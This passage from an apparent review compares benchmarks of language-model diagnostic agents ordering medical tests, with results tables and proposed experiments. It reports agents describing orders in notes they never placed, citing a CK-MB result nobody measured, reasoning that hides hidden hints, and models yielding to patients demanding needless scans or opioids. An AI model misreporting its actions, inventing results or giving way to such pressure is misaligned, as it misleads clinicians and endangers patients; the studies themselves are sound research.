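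Repeat orders inflate the figure further. Hulu-Med-30A3 repeated orders for missing results 1,969 times over the 400 patients, about five times per patient. In the cases where it used all 20 steps, two thirds of its steps were repeat orders for an absent test, most often a CT angiogram. The wording of the benchmark's reply may be part of the cause. The reply begins with "Ordered", followed by a notice that no result is available, so a model could treat the result as pending.

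All three medical models had high rates of empty orders, and they ran out of steps far more often than the general models. None scored higher than the best general models of similar size. *CDPR* (2026), which presents a method for training diagnostic agents to order tests at lower cost, also found that medical training did not carry over to choosing examinations. Training on medical questions and answers evidently doesn't teach a model when to stop ordering tests.

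### Missed emergencies

The agents also failed to order tests that their patients needed. They missed between 24.5% and 45.3% of the time-critical diagnoses. When they missed a heart attack, they had typically seen about one of the three available troponin results. They also tended to stop investigating after a single negative troponin, and missed embolisms and dissections because they never ordered the CT angiogram.

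The agents nevertheless diagnosed embolism best, with 74.8% accuracy, while no other group reached 50%. They ordered a CT angiogram in 77% of these cases, and were right in 84% of the cases with the scan and 44% of those without it. The difference was even larger in the video-based cases in *DynamicDx*, where accuracy was 58.3% when the list of orders obtained a decisive test and 13.9% when it didn't. Neither comparison proves that the test caused the whole difference, because an obvious disease is easier both to diagnose and to choose a test for.

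Qwen3.8-27B spent little, but it missed 30.2% of the time-critical diagnoses, a higher share than two models that spent over three times as much. For patients with an aortic dissection or aneurysm, its median cost was $193, less than the price of a CT angiogram, so in at least half of those cases it can't have ordered one.

In one case, a dialysis patient had a troponin level 39 times the upper limit. Qwen3.8-27B attributed this to kidney disease, which can keep troponin high, and wrote that a rising level would settle the question, but it never ordered a second troponin test. It then cited a normal result for CK-MB, another marker of heart damage, although nobody had measured it. It diagnosed non-cardiac chest pain at a total cost of $93. When given the whole record, the same model diagnosed a heart attack.

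The agent had a good reason to order a test but did not order it, which is the opposite of an ungrounded order. A check that looks only at the orders an agent places would miss this omission.

### The doctors' results

Four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou, China, worked through the same cases under the same rules. On the 307 cases that Wu and colleagues kept, the physicians were right 36.8% of the time and spent a median of $613. Qwen3.8-27B was now given the electrocardiogram tracings, as the physicians were, and was right 57.0% of the time and spent $105. The physicians missed 33.6% of the time-critical diagnoses, compared with 24.8% for the model.

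These numbers don't show that the model is a better emergency doctor. The physicians read machine-translated records in an unfamiliar program and wrote short diagnoses in Chinese, which Wu and colleagues translated back before grading. Each physician saw different patients. Some evidently didn't take every case seriously. Wu and colleagues discarded 70 of 377 attempts because the physician had taken fewer than two actions or finished in under 30 seconds, and 55 of the 70 came from one person.

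The cost comparison is even weaker because the benchmark uses American prices, while the physicians work in Chinese emergency departments. Scans are cheap and quick to get there, so ordering them early is sensible. The physicians ordered about three imaging studies per patient, and the model ordered about one.

One of the four physicians seems to have used a fixed battery too. Their median cost was $941, and half of their workups cost between $918 and $946, a narrower range than any of the ten models had. This physician also had the best score and the lowest rate of missed emergencies among the four. A fixed battery can evidently work tolerably well if it is large enough, at least when radiation and false alarms aren't counted.

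### Published case reports

The chest-pain results suggest that the best agent is the one that strays least from the record. On published case reports, that pattern disappears. Hsu and colleagues tested off-the-shelf models on MedR-Bench and on MedAction-300-Hard, their own set of 300 cases of rare disease. On the rare diseases, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Diagnostic accuracy |
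|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Baichuan-M3 (235B) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| MedGemma (27B) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-QwQ (32B) | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Baichuan-M1 (14B) | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

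GPT-5.4 was by far the best at diagnosis and had the lowest precision. At its average rates, in a case with ten documented tests, it would have ordered six of them and about eight undocumented ones. OpenAI's older o3-mini would have ordered 4.7 of the ten and about four undocumented tests, but it got the diagnosis right much less often.

GPT-5.4 was also the most accurate model on MedR-Bench. o3-mini came second with an accuracy of 0.71, although its F1 of 0.39 was the lowest of the eight models.

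GPT-5.4's extra orders may have been useful, or the model may have more knowledge of rare diseases and depend less on the tests. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because Hsu and colleagues did not follow Wu and colleagues in running the models with no tests and with all tests. The two benchmarks also reward different behavior. EDBench-CP penalizes every order, while MedAction has no penalty for an extra order unless the agent needs another round, which uses one of its eight turns. Patients with rare diseases, like those in MedAction, also often need unusual tests.

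### Hospital records, from 2024 to 2026

Two years earlier, the main problem was that models ordered too few tests. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, replayed the records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder or colon. They tested three chat models based on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Guidelines for all four diseases start with a physical examination, but one of the models, WizardLM, requested it for only 63.9% of patients. Another, Open Assistant, ordered pancreatic enzyme tests for 56.5% of patients with pancreatitis. All three often made a diagnosis without any abdominal scan.

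When the models had to gather their own evidence, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5% for Llama 2 Chat, from 67.8% to 54.9% for Open Assistant, and from 65.1% to 53.9% for WizardLM. Reading test results was at least as big a problem as ordering tests. Even when given the normal range alongside a laboratory value, Llama 2 Chat recognized a low result as low only 26.5% of the time.

Newer agents do far better on patients from the same hospital. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRA, an agent that interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and treatments in a mock hospital record system, and admits the patient with a diagnosis. The paper compares MIRA with four board-certified physicians on 311 cases. Only MIRA was right in 48 cases, and only the physician was right in 18.

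MIRA ordered more blood tests than the physicians and fewer unneeded scans. For the typical patient, it left out half of the blood tests in the record, while the physicians left out 71%. It added slightly more blood tests that weren't in the record (13% against 9%). Its rate of scans absent from the record was lower than the physicians' for 130 patients and higher for 22. But it was more likely than the physicians to leave out a scan that was in the record, especially in pancreatitis. Ferber and colleagues warn that some of the recorded blood tests were probably routine panels with little bearing on the patient's illness, so MIRA did not always need the tests it left out.

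In one example, MIRA ordered tests for a patient with pneumonia. Its imaging request gave the symptoms and the suspected disease, as a doctor's request to a radiologist would. Its laboratory request listed more than two dozen measurements, including a D-dimer, without giving reasons. A reviewer could check whether the scan was appropriate for the suspected disease, but could only guess why MIRA ordered the D-dimer.

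The share of recorded procedures that MIRA and the physicians requested varied sharply by diagnosis. MIRA requested all 37 in appendicitis and 39 of 49 in gallbladder inflammation, while the physicians requested 27 and 29. It requested only 15 of 55 in pancreatitis and 21 of 73 in pancreatic cancer, and the physicians requested 10 and 11. In diverticulitis, MIRA requested none of the three procedures and the physicians requested all three. These procedures include surgery, so the high scores mostly come from diseases where an operation is the standard treatment. Requesting the removal of the appendix after diagnosing appendicitis takes little skill in choosing tests.

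*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* tested a later version of MIRA with newer models on 546 admissions for 12 diseases. Diagnostic accuracy was 91.7% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 89.9% with GLM-5, a large Chinese model, and 86.1% with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. For pancreatitis, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.1%, compared with 44.1% for Open Assistant in Hager and colleagues' study, although the two studies selected their patients differently.

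The same researchers' own agent, Decision2Care, reached 86.5%. Unlike a chatbot, it writes no text and chooses each action from a menu by probability. Its workups did vary with the disease, and in 11 of the 12 diseases the most common path led from the physical examination to the test on which guidelines base the diagnosis, such as an ultrasound for gallbladder inflammation or a head CT for bleeding around the brain. This looks much better than the fixed batteries in EDBench-CP, but the task is easier because an agent could choose the right tests from the complaint alone. A patient with a sudden severe headache and one with pain under the right ribs need different tests from the start, whereas everyone in EDBench-CP has chest pain.

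The researchers also removed results from finished workups and repeated the diagnosis. Removing the pancreatic enzymes lipase and amylase lowered accuracy in pancreatitis by 54 percentage points, while removing either the imaging reports or the routine blood tests didn't change it. A large part of a workup can therefore contribute nothing to the final diagnosis, although a doctor may still need it to rule out other diseases or plan treatment.

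### Orders that exist only in the notes

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent completes a doctor's whole task in a working copy of a hospital record system, whereas the studies above end with a diagnosis. Its 100 tasks are based on real requests for specialist advice at Stanford. In a typical task, the agent searches the patient's record, decides what to do, places the orders and writes a note. Software then checks whether the right orders are in the system.

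The best of 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 28%. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%. About half of the failed steps were failures of clinical reasoning. In the two leading models, these were mostly incomplete answers, and few were wrong conclusions. Almost a fifth of the failed steps were failures to carry out an action. Liu and colleagues found that in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, these were usually orders that the agent described correctly in its note but never placed.

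A patient whose doctor relied on such a note would miss the test, even though the agent's reasoning was sound. As with the missing second troponin, the agent's writing supports a test that it did not order, which is the reverse of an ungrounded order. PhysicianBench is much less informative about ungrounded orders because it checks whether the agent placed the orders a task requires, without comparing each order with a differential. A needless thyroid test could therefore pass unnoticed.

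In all of these studies, the results came from stored records, and no new tests were run. Ferber and colleagues suggest that in real hospitals, an agent's orders should remain drafts until a physician has reviewed, edited and approved them. The physician would then need to know why the agent ordered each test, which a list of blood tests alone doesn't explain.

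## Why orders come apart from the stated differential

A doctor reviewing an agent's draft orders may find that the written differential doesn't explain them. This can happen for several reasons, which call for different remedies. For example, a model that never learned to look for missing information needs different training, but that may not help a model that ordered a CT scan because the patient insisted on one. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and other tasks in which the model never orders a test, so applying it to test ordering takes some guesswork.

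### Training on finished cases

Hsu and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the training data, which consists mostly of questions and worked answers that already contain every result. When a case includes a raised D-dimer, the model practises reasoning from the D-dimer to a clot, but not deciding to measure it. If a patient with chest pain has had no tests, the model may order whatever tests usually accompany chest pain, regardless of its differential. That would fit the fixed battery of tests in EDBench-CP. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) can also push a model towards generic panels.

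One of their experiments bears on this indirectly. They had a strong language model turn published case reports into step-by-step workups in which every order returns an informative result and the steps lead directly to the right diagnosis. They trained II-Medical-8B on these ideal workups alone. On MedR-Bench, the trained model was no better at diagnosis or at matching the documented tests than the untrained model prompted to follow the same steps. It had learned to write a differential and an order in the right format, but got stuck when a case didn't follow the ideal path.

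The ideal workups complicate this explanation because they show orders placed before the results are known, yet these examples alone were not enough. They included no unavailable tests, inconclusive results or changes of mind. Performance improved when Hsu and colleagues added workups in which other models dealt with such setbacks. But this also gave the model more data, written by different teachers, so the setbacks may not explain the improvement. Neither score shows whether the orders followed from the differential.

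### Reasons that may not drive the order

A language model writes its answer in sequence, and each part can draw on everything before it. When the model writes an order, it can use both the patient's history and its own differential, but it does not have to use the differential. It could order a CT scan based only on "chest pain" in the history. The order and the differential would still agree whenever both happened to suit the patient.

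Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer. Medical studies of faithfulness mostly use multiple-choice questions. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) edited such questions and checked whether the model's written reasoning changed to match. In one example, "acute" mountain sickness became "chronic", but Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug. When the edits changed a patient's age or sex, a key finding, or the severity of an illness, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same 72.9% of the time across 11 open models.

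Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the same answer was usually fine. The reasoning's failure to mention the edit is more worrying, though this is sometimes harmless because a patient's new age may have no bearing on the question. The models also scored just as well without written reasoning, and corrupting the reasoning barely affected their accuracy. These results are harder to dismiss, but the models still had the question and may have solved it afresh. The 11 models are also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

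In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three larger models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 exam questions. They blanked out one step of the reasoning at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed. If several steps support the same conclusion, removing one will often leave the answer unchanged, so this doesn't prove that the other 90% played no part in reaching it.

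In their other experiment, they added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. Similarly, if a triage note said that a colleague wanted a CT scan, an agent might order the scan because of the note but give a medical reason instead.

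Running the model again offers little protection against reasoning made up after the fact. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which covers 150 exam questions, reports that a model can answer consistently, and different models can even agree, when the stated reasoning was made up this way. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports that models structure their diagnostic reasoning differently in clinically similar cases.

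### Stated probabilities and decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 on four tasks covering structural heart disease, diabetes, and feverish or crying children.

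In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's decision helped predict whether the patient was ill even when its stated probability was already known, so the decisions used information that the stated probabilities left out. The decisions usually added little. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 5% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The decisions clearly varied with the stated probabilities in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to do so in only one.

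A strong model's stated beliefs can be a fair guide to its decisions. But the stated probability can't have caused the decision, because the model gave them in separate conversations. They must agree because of something they share, such as the model's reading of the case. Likewise, an agent's test orders could match its stated differential without depending on it.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, compared how well models form differentials with how well they choose tests. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the model had to choose a differential, tests, a final diagnosis and a treatment plan, in that order, each time selecting every correct option from a list. The researchers combined the results into a score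 called PrIME-LLM, which is higher when a model does evenly well at every stage. Scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4.

Differentials were the weakest stage. In a regression across all the models, accuracy was 8 percentage points lower on differentials than on test selection, and 13 points higher on final diagnoses than on test selection. Models often failed more than 80% of the differential questions, but this overstates how poorly they did, because Rao and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't fully correct as a failure. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time would get at least one wrong, and so fail the question, about 80% of the time. The same models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%.

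The models did somewhat better at choosing tests than at giving differentials, which suggests that they can pick reasonable tests without a complete differential. If they chose tests by working from their differentials, weak differentials should lead to weak test choices. But the gap is small, and the two kinds of question may differ in difficulty. Rao and colleagues also gave the models a menu of tests, turned reasoning settings off where they could, and didn't check whether each model's tests matched its own differential.

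### Beliefs that don't become actions

A model might have a sound view of the patient and still act badly on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) divides an agent's choice into its belief about the situation, its preferences among outcomes, and the mechanism that turns the two into an action. Suppose an agent orders a thyroid test for the man with chest pain. It may have misjudged his chance of a clot, or it may prefer a complete set of blood tests to a quick answer. The order shows a gap between belief and action only if the agent rates a clot as most likely, has every reason to look for one, and orders the thyroid test anyway.

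That paper finds such a gap in an agent moving around a simple grid described in text. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds one in strategic games, including for beliefs the model has already stated.

The closest medical evidence comes from *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which presents MedEVM, a benchmark of 1,050 published cases. The model receives about 26 findings per case, one at a time. After each finding, it must either wait or end the case by choosing one of ten diagnoses. Three other language models had marked the point in each case where the findings were enough to identify the right diagnosis. Feng and colleagues also used a copy of the conversation to measure how much probability the model gave each diagnosis.

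At the point of sufficient evidence, the nine models gave the correct diagnosis a mean probability of 0.70 to 0.86, yet they often answered before that point or kept waiting after it. These probabilities come only from cases in which the model had not yet answered, which for some models are a small and selected group. Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99.1% of cases, so its mean comes from only about nine cases. Waiting isn't clearly a mistake, because it carries no penalty until the findings run out, and a cautious model that was 80% sure could reasonably wait for more findings.

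Seven of the models also ran in thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. The share of cases they answered early rose to between 94.1% and 99.7%. For Qwen3.8-27B, it rose from 36.6% to 94.1%, while the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 72.9% to 36.8% and its confidence became much less reliable. A model that gives a diagnosis it is wrongly sure of is still acting on its belief, so the problem looks more like inaccurate beliefs than a failure to act on them.

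Changing the order of the findings gives better evidence of a gap. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the point of sufficient evidence, 29.0% to 52.9% of outcomes changed, depending on the model. When both runs in a pair reached that point, the model's probabilities were nearly the same, but the outcomes still often differed.

MedEVM measures when a model stops. It can't show whether models choose the right tests, because its findings arrive in a fixed order whatever the model does. A model that stops too soon will miss tests its patient needs, but that is a different fault from ordering a scan unrelated to anything on its differential.

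*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* reports much closer agreement in Decision2Care, a system that does choose its own tests. When the leading disease on its differential changed, the diagnosis it would record changed at the same step or the next. But this result is about the recorded diagnosis, not the test orders, and it may not carry over to chatbots because Decision2Care isn't one.

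### Pressure from the patient

Patients sometimes ask for tests they don't need, and a model trained to please its users may agree. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,425 emergency visits in which Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patient and 19 models, including Gemini itself, played the doctor. The patient demanded a CT scan for a typical migraine, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or opioids for a strained back, and kept pushing for ten exchanges. The doctor's instructions included the guideline against the request.

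The models complied with 44.0% of requests for CT scans, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because the danger of opioids is vivid and immediate, while an unnecessary scan causes harm slowly, through radiation and incidental findings. They did not test this explanation. GPT-5's results fit it well, since the model never agreed to opioids or antibiotics but agreed to the scan in 52% of visits. GPT-5 mini's results don't fit, because it agreed to opioids slightly more often (56%) than to scans (52%).

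The model mattered far more than the patient's tactics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never gave in to a request, and Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. Appeals to fear, stories about friends, flat insistence and citations of supposed studies worked about equally well.

This study measured actual test orders, so it is more direct evidence than the exam questions. However, every simulated patient applied pressure. The study had no comparison group of patients who described the same headache without asking for anything, so it can't show how many scans the models would have ordered anyway. Peng and colleagues also recorded whether the doctor agreed, not whether the scan matched a differential. If a model still considered the headache a migraine and ordered the scan in response to the pressure, the order would have been ungrounded. If the pressure had instead led the model to add a brain tumor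 to its differential, the order would match the differential, and the error would be in the differential itself.

This kind of pressure can't explain the ungrounded orders in MedAction, where the agent works with a stored record and there is no patient to argue with the agent.

### An assigned specialty

Developers often tell a model to act as a particular kind of doctor, and the model may then adopt that specialty's testing habits. In *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played several specialists who saw the same invented patient, a child with sudden, severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. One disputed explanation is an immune reaction to streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat. When the researchers asked the psychiatrist agent why nobody had ordered a strep test, it replied: "Because we don't do strep tests. That is done by a pediatrician."

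In another invented case, a neurologist agent ordered a brain MRI, which revealed a mass. The agent did not order the available blood count or lumbar puncture (a needle sample of spinal fluid). Moore and colleagues note that it ordered no tests to rule out other causes. Skipping the lumbar puncture was arguably a good choice, since the procedure can be dangerous when a mass is blocking the flow of spinal fluid.

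These are anecdotes, mostly about tests that an agent left out. A role could also produce ungrounded orders, such as a "cardiologist" ordering a heart ultrasound for everyone, but Moore and colleagues don't report that. Nor did they compare the specialists' orders with those of an agent without a role. The roles were also more than job titles, since the pediatrician's instructions included a warning against unnecessary laboratory tests and a guideline against strep tests for children without a sore throat. The psychiatrist's explanation came afterward, so it may be no more faithful than the reasoning Afolabi and colleagues tested.

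In one of their experiments, the pediatrician agent's early responses expressed doubt that an infection was to blame. The agent moved towards that explanation sooner when the researchers asked for its ten most likely diagnoses before asking for its assessment. Asking an agent to write a differential can therefore change its conclusions as well as record them.

### Losing track in a long workup

After several rounds of tests, an agent has to keep track of what it ordered, what the results were and which diagnoses the tests were meant to distinguish. Suppose it orders a troponin and a D-dimer to tell a heart attack from a clot in the lungs. If the D-dimer is high but the agent has lost track of why it ordered the test, it may order a thyroid test next instead of a CT scan to look for the clot.

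Hsu and colleagues propose this explanation based on failed cases, and the repeated orders in several benchmarks fit it. To guard against the problem when generating training cases, they showed the model a running record of every test and result, along with its own reasoning from the last two turns. The record should prevent repeat orders, but on its sixth turn the model can no longer see what it wrote on its second, including why it ordered any test then.

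The experiments did not vary the length of the conversation while keeping the facts the same, so the effect of length on test choice remains an inference. Late turns also differ from early ones because the obvious tests are already done and the cases that last longest are probably the hardest.

### An experiment to separate the causes

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) concludes, as Jiang and colleagues do, that testing faithfulness requires changing something and observing the result. Afolabi and colleagues did this by blanking out steps. For test ordering, the natural thing to change is the differential.

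Suppose an agent reads the history of the man with chest pain and writes a list headed by pulmonary embolism. The researchers pause it before it orders anything and make three copies of the conversation:

- In one copy, they leave the list alone.
- In another, they replace embolism with pericarditis, the inflammation around the heart, for which an ultrasound of the heart is a more useful test.
- In the last, they keep the same diseases and only reword them, to check that editing alone doesn't disturb the agent.

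The history, examination and results are the same in every copy, and each copy runs many times because a model's output varies by chance. The history must also fit both diseases about equally well, since an agent would be right to ignore a disease that didn't fit.

If the agent orders a CT angiogram in 80% of runs with the original list and 20% with pericarditis at the top, the written list strongly affects its orders. If the share stays near 80%, the list has little influence. The researchers could then restore the original list and rewrite the history so that a clot is no longer plausible. If the agent stops ordering the scan, it is responding to the case without relying on its list. If it still orders the scan, it is probably doing so out of habit.

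To show a gap between belief and action, the researchers would also need to ask the agent for the probability of each disease. They would ask in a separate branch of each copy so that the question can't affect the orders. If the edited list raises the probability of pericarditis but the orders stay the same, the agent's belief has changed without affecting its actions. If the probability also stays the same, the edit didn't change the agent's belief.

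The same setup can test the other influences. Researchers could vary whether the patient is calm or insistent, whether the agent has a specialty, and whether it receives the whole conversation or a short summary of the same results. In each comparison, they would keep the stated differential fixed and count the orders that no longer match it.

Many of the strongest models reason in hidden text before they reply, and outsiders can't edit that text. It might still contain the original differential, so if researchers edit the stated differential and the order doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret. Open models avoid this problem. They would also allow a proper test of the training explanation, which changing the prompt can't provide. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same patients for the same length of time. One copy would get complete records, and the other would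 get each result only after ordering the test. If the explanation is right, the second copy should place fewer ungrounded orders on new patients.

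## Prompts, panels of agents and guidelines that require a reason for each test

Retraining a model takes time and money, and researchers can do it only if they have access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Changing the instructions is cheaper and works with any model. A developer can require an agent to write down a reason before each order, in the hope that it will then order only tests it has a reason for. With the man who has chest pain, the agent might have to fill in three lines on every turn:

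- Differential: heart attack, pulmonary embolism, strained muscle.
- Question that would best separate them: could he have a clot in his lungs?
- Order: D-dimer, because a low level would make a clot very unlikely.

If an order form requires a reason for each test, an agent with no grounds for a thyroid test would have to make up a reason to order one. A doctor could then see that reason and reject the order.

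*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive AI diagnoses, uses a prompt that has the model take a history, suggest possible diseases and then order at most two tests per turn. The limit discourages large panels, but the prompt's ordering rules don't require any link between a test and a suspected disease.

Hsu and colleagues use a stricter prompt. After each round of results, the model has to explain how normal or missing results changed its assessment of the diagnosis, then list only new tests. The prompt also bans words such as "Await" to prevent stalling. These rules would prevent a second D-dimer but still allow a thyroid test that came with a stated purpose.

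In *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the agent updates its differential before each request for information and gives every disease a probability. When the agent tries to finish, a monitor outside the model checks whether the probabilities have settled on a few diseases and whether the agent has opened enough of the patient's record. If either requirement is unmet, the monitor sends the agent back for more evidence, though it relaxes both requirements as the case goes on. Zeng and colleagues report that the system improved diagnosis, though the size of the improvement varied by model.

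The monitor guards against an agent becoming confident too early, but it could also cause ungrounded orders. An agent that has already seen a clot on the CT scan might have to open unrelated parts of the record to raise the share it has opened. Reading a stored record is harmless, but in a hospital the same rule would mean doing more tests on the patient.

### A panel of doctors played by one model

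Nori and colleagues built a more elaborate system, MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with a probability for each, and updates it after every new finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate the diseases on the list.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis, points out findings that don't fit and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
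- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper ways to get the same information and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel hasn't contradicted itself.

The panel debates and then agrees whether to ask questions, order tests or, if it is sure enough, give a diagnosis. In one version, a separate call to a language model adds up the spending so far and estimates the price of each proposed test. The panel can cancel a test after seeing its estimated price.

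Nori and colleagues tested MAI-DxO on SDBench, their benchmark of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to get everything else from the gatekeeper, the language model that holds the case file. The gatekeeper refuses vague requests, so the agent has to order a "CBC", say, rather than "blood work". Each visit costs $300, however many questions the agent asks. Test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list.

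In a published transcript, the MAI-DxO panel assessed a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, whose scans had shown thickened tissue around her heart, kidneys and major blood vessels. The panel asked 15 questions over three rounds before it ordered any tests. It then listed three diseases: IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder that can scar many organs), Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare build-up of immune cells in the tissues) and lymphoma. It chose the level of IgG4, an antibody, as the decisive test because the test is cheap and a high level would strongly support the leading diagnosis, IgG4-related disease.

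After the level came back normal, the panel moved IgG4-related disease to third place and put Erdheim-Chester disease first. It then ordered a biopsy of the tissue around the kidneys and X-rays of the leg bones, where Erdheim-Chester disease often leaves a pattern that is rare in lymphoma. The panel's orders followed closely from its differential and changed along with it.

Other orders had weaker reasons. Dr. Test-Chooser added a blood count and a basic metabolic panel to the IgG4 test as a "safety-net", and Dr. Stewardship approved them because they were cheap. The thickened tissue around the woman's kidneys would have been a good reason to check her kidney function, but the agents didn't mention it. The reason they gave would apply to almost any patient. A panel of agents like this one can therefore approve an ungrounded order if the test is cheap.

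The transcript also shows how much SDBench relies on invented results. The gatekeeper made up the IgG4 level, the biopsy report and the X-ray findings while it had access to the final diagnosis. Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) argue in *MeDxAgent* that this practice can leak the answer and inflate accuracy, although the physicians who reviewed a sample of the gatekeeper's replies found no leaks.

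### Accuracy and cost

MAI-DxO's main results use OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025:

| | Cases | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, basic prompt | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

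The physicians worked under conditions that made a low score likely. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not use search engines, language models or other references, partly because the published cases are easy to find online. In ordinary practice, they could have looked things up or referred many of these patients to a specialist. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41% right. Seeing only the 56 newest cases didn't put them at a disadvantage, because the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set.

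The journal chose its cases because they were difficult and instructive, and none of the patients was healthy. SDBench therefore can't show how many false alarms MAI-DxO would cause among ordinary patients.

Compared with o3 alone, o3 using the panel with a budget cut the cost by 69% and was slightly more accurate. But the basic prompt for o3 alone didn't mention cost, and told the model to be sure to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis. Some of the saving may therefore come simply from telling the model that tests cost money. Sanghvi and colleagues point out that studies of such panels, including this one, usually report the gain for the whole system without measuring what each role contributes. We therefore can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from choosing tests to fit a written differential diagnosis.

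Nori and colleagues also read cases in which o3 and the panel disagreed. They concluded that o3 tended to stick with its first impression and to order tests that were reasonable given its differential, but not the ones that would reduce uncertainty most for the money. If they are right, many of o3's wasteful orders were grounded but poor value, and the panel mainly corrected that fault rather than ungrounded ordering. However, the basic prompt didn't ask for a differential, so Nori and colleagues had to infer what o3 suspected.

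In one of these cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Off-the-shelf o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison inside the hospital in the first round. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer, he admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

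Ordering tests one at a time also saved money. On the 56 newest cases, MAI-DxO was right 83.9% of the time whether it ordered tests singly or in batches of up to three, but the average cost was $3,991 when it ordered singly and $5,084 when it ordered in batches. When each result arrives before the next order, the panel can skip tests that the result made unnecessary. Nori and colleagues still used batches for their main results, because real patients would have to wait longer and give blood more often if doctors ordered every test separately.

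The panel also raised other models' accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, and weaker models gained the most. Later evidence is mixed. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* cites a study in which a simulated panel of physicians, evidently MAI-DxO or a closely related system, beat generalists on both published cases and emergency records from a Boston hospital. But in *GraphDx*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran MAI-DxO as a baseline for their own system and found that it more than doubled the cost of testing with one model and did badly with a weaker one.

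### When to start using the differential

An agent that chooses its tests to fit a differential diagnosis can do worse if the differential is still poor. Sanghvi and colleagues measured this with MeDxAgent, which interviews a simulated patient. They used 4,421 cases from exam questions and published reports, and ran most of their experiments on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The patient answers only from the case description and says "I don't know" when the description doesn't contain the answer. The agent can ask about test results, but it doesn't order tests or pay for them.

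After each answer, one part of the system names three possible diagnoses and its confidence in each. Another part writes the next question. In the basic version, it doesn't see the three diagnoses. In what Sanghvi and colleagues call differential questioning, it receives them along with the reasoning behind them, and has to ask something that would help to tell them apart. This is close to the three-line form for the man with chest pain. Its effect on accuracy depended on when it began:

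| Start of differential questioning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 51.7% |
| Turn 2 | 34.7% |
| Turn 5 | 50.4% |
| Turn 10 | 52.8% |

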